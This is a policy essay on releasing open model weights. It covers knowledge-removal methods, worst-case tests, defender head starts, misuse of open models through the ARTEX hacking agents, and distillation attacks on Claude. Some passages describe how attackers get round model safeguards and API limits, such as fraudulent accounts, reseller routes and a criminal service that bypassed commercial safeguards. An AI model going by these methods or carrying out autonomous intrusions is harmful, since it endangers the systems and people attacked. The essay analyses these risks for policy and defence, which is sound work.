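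The researchers tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module removed knowledge of a subject about as well as never training on it, without hurting general performance. Restoring the knowledge with a small amount of training was about as hard as it was for models trained on filtered data. In another test, where few of the documents had subject labels, GRAM removed the knowledge better than filtering did, according to the technical post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog.

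Modular training would suit open release well, because a lab could sell the complete model through its API and publish a copy without the dangerous modules. Amodei mentioned this kind of training in his July statement for Anthropic.

GRAM is far from ready for that. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could complete dangerous tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

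A very large model could exceed a capability threshold even with the module deleted, because the threshold concerns absolute ability. After deletion, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects that deletion was meant to remove. The gap between having the module and deleting it did grow with model size, but the researchers measured that gap relative to the computing power used in training.

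### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training data for K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, before publishing the weights. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with that material.

Filtering removed only 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement over K3, or about a sixth, and the published model still solves four tasks in five. However, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models could do. K3.1 Pro met that aim, scoring less than five points below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Constantin notes that Moonshot also considers K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models.

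Moonshot's comparison addresses the second of OpenAI's two questions for gpt-oss, whether a release advances what open models can do. It does not show whether 81% is safe. The figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it, while a worst-case test would measure the model after someone had retrained it on the missing material.

Two things likely explain why filtering achieved less here than in the biology experiment. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so the filter could only affect what the model learned afterwards. And hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve.

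Safeguards built into the weights are most likely to help with biological risks, where a leak would also do the most lasting harm. A lab that wants to publish a strong coding model will probably have to accept most of the hacking risk or wait until defences improve.

### The cost of the review

Judging by what is public, clearing gpt-oss took moderate effort for a company of OpenAI's size. The July delay lasted about three weeks. The paper on the worst-case tests has five authors and thanks more than 30 other people by name, most of whom only gave feedback. To set the human baselines, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates for one test and 12 for another, and it can reuse those results. A lab that spent as much on the simulated attack as it assumed an attacker would spend would pay millions of dollars for computing power.

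Filtering takes little computation by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training computation on filtering, which took a day and a half on 80 processors. A frontier lab has far more text to process, but filtering should still be a small share of its training computation. Repeating the training because the filter missed something would take more.

Releasing a model's weights requires a heavier review before launch than hosting the model, but not necessarily more work or money over the model's life. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It also has to pay for monitoring and emergency response for as long as it sells the model, while the developer of an open model has no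 such duty once the weights are public.

Full safety tests are a much greater burden for a small developer. A university that trains a model for $500,000 cannot spend several million simulating an attack on it. Such a model is usually well behind the open models people can already download, so comparing it with those should be enough. Developers near the frontier, where the full tests are needed, can generally afford them.

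For those developers, lost time may matter more than money. In early December, the best closed models had a 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, and three weeks of worst-case tests would use up almost a quarter of a lead that size.

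## Whether published weights help attackers or defenders more

Worst-case tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, but publishing the weights gives defenders the same model. If defenders gain more from it than attackers do, publishing even a dangerous model could make people safer.

In the July 2026 letter hosted on Microsoft's website, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He thinks the opposite is "at least as likely".

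The signatories and Amodei could both be right, because a lab can give defenders a comparable model without giving it to everyone. The signatories' argument supports publishing frontier weights only if restricted access would leave out too many defenders, or if attackers will soon have an equally good model anyway. Amodei's worry matters most where defenders take longer than attackers to use a new ability. Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends largely on how quickly a defence can reach the people it protects, which differs greatly between software and biology.

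### The interval between finding a flaw and fixing it

To break into a computer system, an attacker needs one usable flaw and a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a patch (an update that fixes the flaw), and users have to install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the later steps.

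Suppose a new model lets anyone find a flaw in widely used server software within 5 days. Attackers need another 5 days to build a working attack. Defenders need 10 days to confirm and report the flaw, maintainers need 15 to write and test a patch, and most users take 60 to install it. If both sides get the model at the same time, the attack is ready after 10 days, but most users aren't patched until day 90. The table shows what happens if defenders get the model first.

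| Defenders' head start | Attack ready | Most users patched | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 10 | Day 90 | 80 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | Day 90 | 50 |
| 60 days | Day 70 | Day 90 | 20 |
| 90 days | Day 100 | Day 90 | 0 |

A lab that publishes its best model on launch day gives defenders no head start. If users took 120 days to install the patch instead of 60, even a 90-day head start would leave them exposed for 50 days. A delay that long could easily happen in a hospital or factory that can't often switch its machines off. The example also understates the risk to defenders, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch, even without the new model.

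Real maintainers also have a backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these severe ones. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

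By then, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

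In the long run, defenders may well benefit more than attackers, as Anthropic expects. Developers can use a strong model to find and fix flaws in new code before users install it, which leaves fewer for attackers with the same model to find. The danger is greatest in the months after a new ability appears. But stronger models arrive every few months, so one such period may begin before the last has ended.

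### Early access for defenders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, offering Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations while withholding it from general release. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

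In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, reaches more people. It began in February with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April OpenAI started expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

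By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw that was already public. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. For approved users, it writes one so they can test their patches, but it won't run the program against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 rather than more capable, will also run it against a live website. OpenAI offered this version in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, with stricter verification.

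Early access can give defenders a head start that publishing the weights can't, because attackers can download published weights on the same day as defenders. Under early access, the lab can also monitor approved users and close the account of anyone who starts attacking other people's systems.

However, the arrangement leaves out most defenders. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had admitted or selected about 200 organisations. Even if only 200,000 need the tools, that is one in a thousand. A small hospital benefits when its software supplier is in the programme, but it still has to find the mistakes in its own network setup. OpenAI's broader scheme helps, but defenders also need the company's approval to join it, and only a few get the most permissive model.

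Defenders inside these programmes can lose access too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A security team with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the models.

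Existing open-weight models already meet part of this need. Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The case for publishing frontier weights becomes much stronger once attackers have equivalent models, because withholding the weights then mainly handicaps defenders the lab has not approved. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. For software, a lab could reasonably give access to selected defenders first, then to API customers, and publish the weights only after users had installed most of the patches.

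### The cost of patching quickly

Defenders can shorten the interval by skipping some testing, but a faulty patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. In November 2026, a series of outages affected Microsoft 365, airlines and several large banks. Cybersecurity experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

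The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said organisations were putting emergency patches into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that everything else depends on.

The evidence is circumstantial. The causes of several outages were still unclear, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no indication that they were related. The National Security Agency's disruption happened during scheduled maintenance (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*). Still, a twentyfold increase in fixes would plausibly cause some failures, and a sudden public release of a frontier model would put defenders under even more pressure to rush.

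Companies may not have to rush every patch. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been used in real attacks. A company that could predict which vulnerabilities attackers would use could rush those patches and test the rest properly. But AI reduces the work an attack takes, so attackers may start to exploit flaws that were not worth their time before.

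Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, although she accepts that patching on this scale can cause problems. She is now a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that signed the July letter. Her judgement concerns AI in general, including closed models that defenders can get before attackers do, so it only weakly supports publishing the weights of the strongest models.

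### Why biology is different

People can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It had enormous funding but took most of a year to get a first vaccine authorised, and longer to vaccinate most adults.

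If figures like these are used in the earlier example, a three-month head start makes almost no difference. Defenders could spend the time on measures that work against many pathogens, such as better masks, air filtration and checks on synthetic DNA orders, but these also take years to put in place.

This argument assumes that a model can give people practical abilities they lack. The best public test of that assumption had a mostly reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no scientific instruction.

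The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

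The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, so it is a better guide to open weights than a study of people using ordinary accounts. But only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a doubling in the completion rate. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist stuck on one step might gain more than they did, or less.

The bigger problem is the trial's age. If open-weight models trail closed ones by months, people have probably been able to download models as good as those it tested for some time. The trial is therefore better evidence about models that are already public than about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would add by publishing their best weights now.

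The labs have raised their risk ratings since the trial began. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology while the participants were still working. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons.

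These ratings are partly precautionary, and labs base them largely on written tests. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can overstate what novices achieve in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would show much more. Until someone does, a null result from models more than a year old is a poor basis for publishing weights that nobody can take back, especially when the defence would take years.

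### The record of misuse

Attackers have used open-weight models. In June 2025 Google identified malware that the Russian state hacking group APT28 had disguised as an image generator. While running, the malware sent requests through Hugging Face's API to Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The group used the model to generate commands during live operations against Ukraine, according to *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026).

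The largest documented cases involve ARTEX, a free program that appeared in the summer of 2026. A hacker connects it to any language model and gives it a target, and its AI agents look for weaknesses, try attacks and change tactics when something fails. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The attackers ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. According to an FBI alert printed in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

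A Chinese state-aligned group also used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. Microsoft found that most of the group's attempts failed but that some gained privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). It often isn't public which model a hacker connects to ARTEX, so not every ARTEX attack can be counted as misuse of open weights. ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but the FBI says it is still spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

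In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks says open-weight models are nearing frontier capabilities and, combined with AI hacking tools, are "really hitting organizations hard". Google's John Hultquist said some firms that respond to break-ins were turning customers away. He also said automated attacks may be easier to detect because they create a lot of suspicious activity, though a thief may only need to get the data out before anyone reacts.

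More misuse has been documented for closed models. Vehent recounts that OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, and that Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that ran about 80 to 90% autonomously. In a study of people who used its models for cyber operations, Anthropic found that the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, actually relied on commercial APIs whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Amazon reported that hackers using ARTEX have also stolen other people's AI credentials, so that someone else pays for the attack and appears to be the customer.

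Misuse of closed models is more likely to become public, so these numbers are not evidence that closed models are more dangerous. Developers of closed models search their logs and publish what they find, while investigators usually learn about misuse of open models only if an attacker is careless. In the Korean case, the security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from the attackers' servers. If the attackers had protected those servers better, the public might not know which models they used.

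When people run an open model privately, the developer has no log of it, so nobody can say how often criminals use these models, how many attempts fail or whether the model made a difference. Hosts such as Hugging Face can see some of the use, but not what happens on an attacker's own machine. This gap is particularly serious in biology, where someone could spend months asking a downloaded model for help without any outside company noticing. Researchers therefore can't infer much about how many people have tried from the absence of known cases.

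The known cases are also better evidence of what cheap automation can do than of what frontier models can do. Vehent describes the ARTEX attackers' models as mid-tier and their methods as old. The attackers guessed passwords, abused trusted applications and used bank services that returned customers' records to anyone who supplied the right identifier. Organisations can fix those weaknesses without waiting for a patch. A published frontier model would be a greater danger than a mid-tier one to organisations that have already fixed them, because it could find flaws that nobody knows about yet.

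## Whether Western restraint matters when Chinese labs publish

The open-weight models in the South Korean attacks, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, came from Chinese developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not have stopped the attackers from getting them by keeping their own weights closed. If Chinese labs publish a model as good as Fable or Astra a few months after those models go on sale, American restraint delays attackers by only that long. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts, what defenders do with it, and whether publishing American weights would help Chinese labs build their next models sooner.

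### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier, which matches the time since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. R1 showed users its full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1, and DeepSeek's licence let anyone train other models on that reasoning.

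A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Altman made his remark about being on the wrong side of history the same week, and OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. In Moonshot's own tests it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and sometimes to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity.

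Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists them among that month's releases. Raschka's figure of 95 days for K3 fits that date, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Few people can run K3 at home, because at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than three times as much as Muse Spark Open. The release mainly let other companies host a model that Moonshot didn't have the chips to serve.

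The American reaction was more hostile than in 2025. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that K3 seemed very good but wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, more mildly, that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, although the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models. Meta returned to open weights the following month and Amazon published Ergo in December, but OpenAI has not released a new general-purpose open model since K3.

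### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

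"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. K2.6 had not caught up on the strict test, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two may be equally capable.

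Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla estimated that the horizons of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the closed model manages 12 hours, the open one manages about seven.

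A lag in months can therefore be misleading when the pace of progress changes, because open models could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubled every three months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean closed models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long as open models could.

Raschka's late-2026 figures for Chinese models are lower than Epoch's average. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so measurements taken on release day make open models look closer than they usually are. Epoch's average is higher partly because it includes the waits between releases. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was already 175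 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and finds that the gap peaked at nearly 10 months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 selected benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, only a month after the peak in the first paper.

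### What the averages miss

In the same 17-benchmark study, open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers of open models may be tuning them more heavily for the public tests. Epoch gives a similar warning and adds that leading labs do not always release their best models. The models attackers can download are therefore probably more than four months behind the best ones inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

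The gap also varies by task. At launch, K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for website code. On professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may gain a further advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose model runs mostly on other companies' machines sees much less of that feedback.

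In deciding whether to publish weights, how far Chinese models trail in dangerous abilities such as hacking matters more than how far they trail on average. K3 was about three months behind on general tests, but it did far worse than the best closed models on the British and American institutes' hacking tests. Moonshot then greatly improved its models' hacking ability within three months. A lab that relied on the general tests would have overestimated what attackers could do with K3 in July, and might then have been surprised by how fast K3's successor improved.

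### What a four-month delay buys

Suppose that on 1 January a lab has a model with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has. If the lab publishes the weights, attackers get the ability in January. If it only sells access, they get the ability from a Chinese open model around 1 May. The marginal risk of publishing is the harm attackers would do with the ability in those four months, because from May onwards they have it either way.

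Those four months matter most if defenders can use them to remove the weaknesses. This table shows the share of harm that withholding prevents for gaps of different lengths. It assumes defenders start work in January and harm occurs at a steady rate until they finish.

| Open-closed gap | Defence takes 3 months | Defence takes 6 months | Defence takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 67% | 33% | 3% |
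| 4 months | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| 9 months | 100% | 100% | 15% |

Chinese open-weight models were about two months behind the Western frontier when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, but private tests suggest a range of gaps centered on nine months. Defenders might fix software flaws in six months, so withholding Western weights would prevent much more of the harm from those flaws if the gap is nine months than if it is two. Withholding would prevent little of the harm from a new pathogen under any of these estimates.

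However, preventing even a small share of a very large loss can be worthwhile. If the ability would cause expected losses of $100 billion over five years, a four-month delay would prevent nearly $7 billion of them. Publishing without the delay would be better only if users would lose more than that by waiting for the weights.

The example also covers only one release. A lab that withholds the weights of every model keeps attackers about four months behind, so defenders who buy access always have the better model. This continuing advantage is worth more than a single delay, provided that defenders can get access and use it.

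The delay depends on all three companies keeping their weights closed, though, and any one of them, or Meta, could end it. If Google published the weights of a model as good as Fable, for example, Anthropic would gain almost nothing by keeping Fable closed.

### What a rival could build on American weights

The example so far assumes that Chinese open models arrive in May whatever the American lab does. Publishing the weights would probably also make later Chinese models arrive sooner.

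A Chinese lab that downloaded a frontier model could skip the initial training, which takes the most chips. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much training computation as GPT-5, although it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. The lab could spend its own chips on post-training, which is how Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro in three months. If it did the same with an American model published in January, it could release a better one in April. Without the American weights, it would still be trying to match the January model.

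A Chinese lab with the weights could also distill the model into smaller ones more easily. An API customer usually gets only the text of an answer, while someone with the weights can record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which carries much more information. Nobody could close the lab's account or limit how many questions it asked. The Chinese military could run the model on its own network, where no American company would see what it was used for.

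This is the best strategic argument against publishing a frontier model, but it hardly applies to a model that Chinese labs have already matched. They would learn little from an American model at the level of K3.1 Pro that they could not learn from K3.1 Pro, unless the American model had an unusual design or was much better at a particular task.

The argument also assumes that the Chinese labs cannot get unpublished weights. If Chinese intelligence can steal them, withholding publication mainly keeps the weights from everyone else. This is one reason Anthropic's work on weight security matters to this debate.

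### Whether closed weights cede developers to China

The opposing strategic argument is that developers who want open weights will build on Chinese models if American ones are too weak. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes open weights as an area that China currently dominates.

Usage data supports this. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models by token volume in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks.

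OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market because a company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic does not appear in its figures. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so many developers seem to try open models and then use a closed one in the finished product.

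*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks the leading American labs risk losing ground if developers around the world find Chinese models the easiest to adopt. He calls it a mistake to give up on open weights. If Chinese models became the default, universities could teach students on them, tool makers could support them first, and products built on them in other countries might repeat Chinese censors' account of events unless someone retrained the models.

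The lock-in is probably weaker than for an operating system, however. Most hosts offer many models through similar APIs, so a developer can often switch by changing a few settings and repeating some tests. A company that has fine-tuned its own version has more to redo. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, expects open ecosystems to win in the long run but says new open models may come from large American companies instead of Alibaba or Moonshot.

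An American lab could win these developers back without publishing its best model. On 3 December, a model slightly better than K3.1 Pro, and still well behind the frontier, would have been enough. The argument about influence is therefore a good criticism of OpenAI, whose last general-purpose open model is sixteen months old, but a weak reason to publish Astra. The weakness of publishing a slightly better model is that Moonshot could respond with a better one still. If each side kept trying to have the best open model, both would end up publishing ever closer to the frontier.

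### The accusations of distillation

Some American officials think Chinese labs owe their position mostly to American models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is roughly 850 a day per account, which is hard to explain as ordinary use by one person.

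The US government published its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The report names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also says that DeepSeek's quoted cost of $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which it built R1, is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data taken from American models.

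China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had been less categorical in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says.

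A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models, since some have published papers about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including a paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

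It is harder to establish how much this explains, and parts of the agencies' account do not fit the dates. They list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But all three came out between July and September 2025, so they cannot account for the original R1, which shocked investors that January. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both.

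The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, and the US export controls had taken it offline for nearly three of them. Moonshot could have collected useful material in the remaining time, but presumably it had done most of K3's training by then. The agencies list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as another of Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

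The volume of data also suggests that distillation is one factor among several. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation come to 16 billion tokens. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many. Distillation could not have replaced pretraining, but it could have contributed a lot to post-training, where a few thousand good examples of solving hard problems can make a visible difference.

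### How API access leaks a model's abilities

A lab that sells a model's answers also sells the data needed to distil the model. Usage rules forbid customers to train rival models on the answers, but to enforce them the lab has to identify the customers who are doing it. The agencies say Chinese companies buy access through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", spread their requests over many accounts and cloud providers, and switch automatically to another route when a lab blocks one. Each account may look like an ordinary software company's.

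Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially valuable for training a student model, because the student can learn to imitate the teacher's method from the intermediate steps. A student trained only on final answers has to infer how the teacher reached them.

In October 2026 Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens since it restricted access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent and describes the evidence as early. The estimate can only cover distillers that Anthropic has found, and distillers can still learn from Claude's final answers.

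These defences also affect honest customers. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for them to check why it gave an answer, a check OpenAI wanted researchers to be able to make with gpt-oss. The agencies also advise labs to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so a customer wrongly suspected of it might get worse answers without knowing.

Anthropic's change may help show how much Chinese labs rely on distillation. If distillation is the main reason they keep up, and OpenAI and Google introduce defences as effective as Anthropic's, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027. If it stays at three or four months, the Chinese labs' own engineering probably matters more than Washington thinks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot launched it in October and may have gathered much of its training data before the restrictions took effect.

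Because of the leak, the four-month countdown starts when a lab begins selling access, not when it finishes training. A lab that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict access as well as withhold the weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The US government has gone further and treated access itself as an export. According to Khawam, its June order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Publishing the weights would still leak far more than the API does, and a lab can close some of the API's leaks later.

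### Whether Chinese labs will keep publishing

The case against American restraint depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish models near the frontier. They have had good commercial reasons to do so. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3, and Chan argues that publishing the weights allowed Moonshot to use chips that other companies had bought. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. Publishing weights also suits the Chinese government's message abroad. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing".

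Chan thinks the chip shortage makes open weights more attractive to Chinese labs but does not fully explain their strategy. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to tighten chip controls, which may keep Chinese models weaker but also give the labs a stronger reason to publish them. That reason will fade if the labs get enough chips to serve their own customers.

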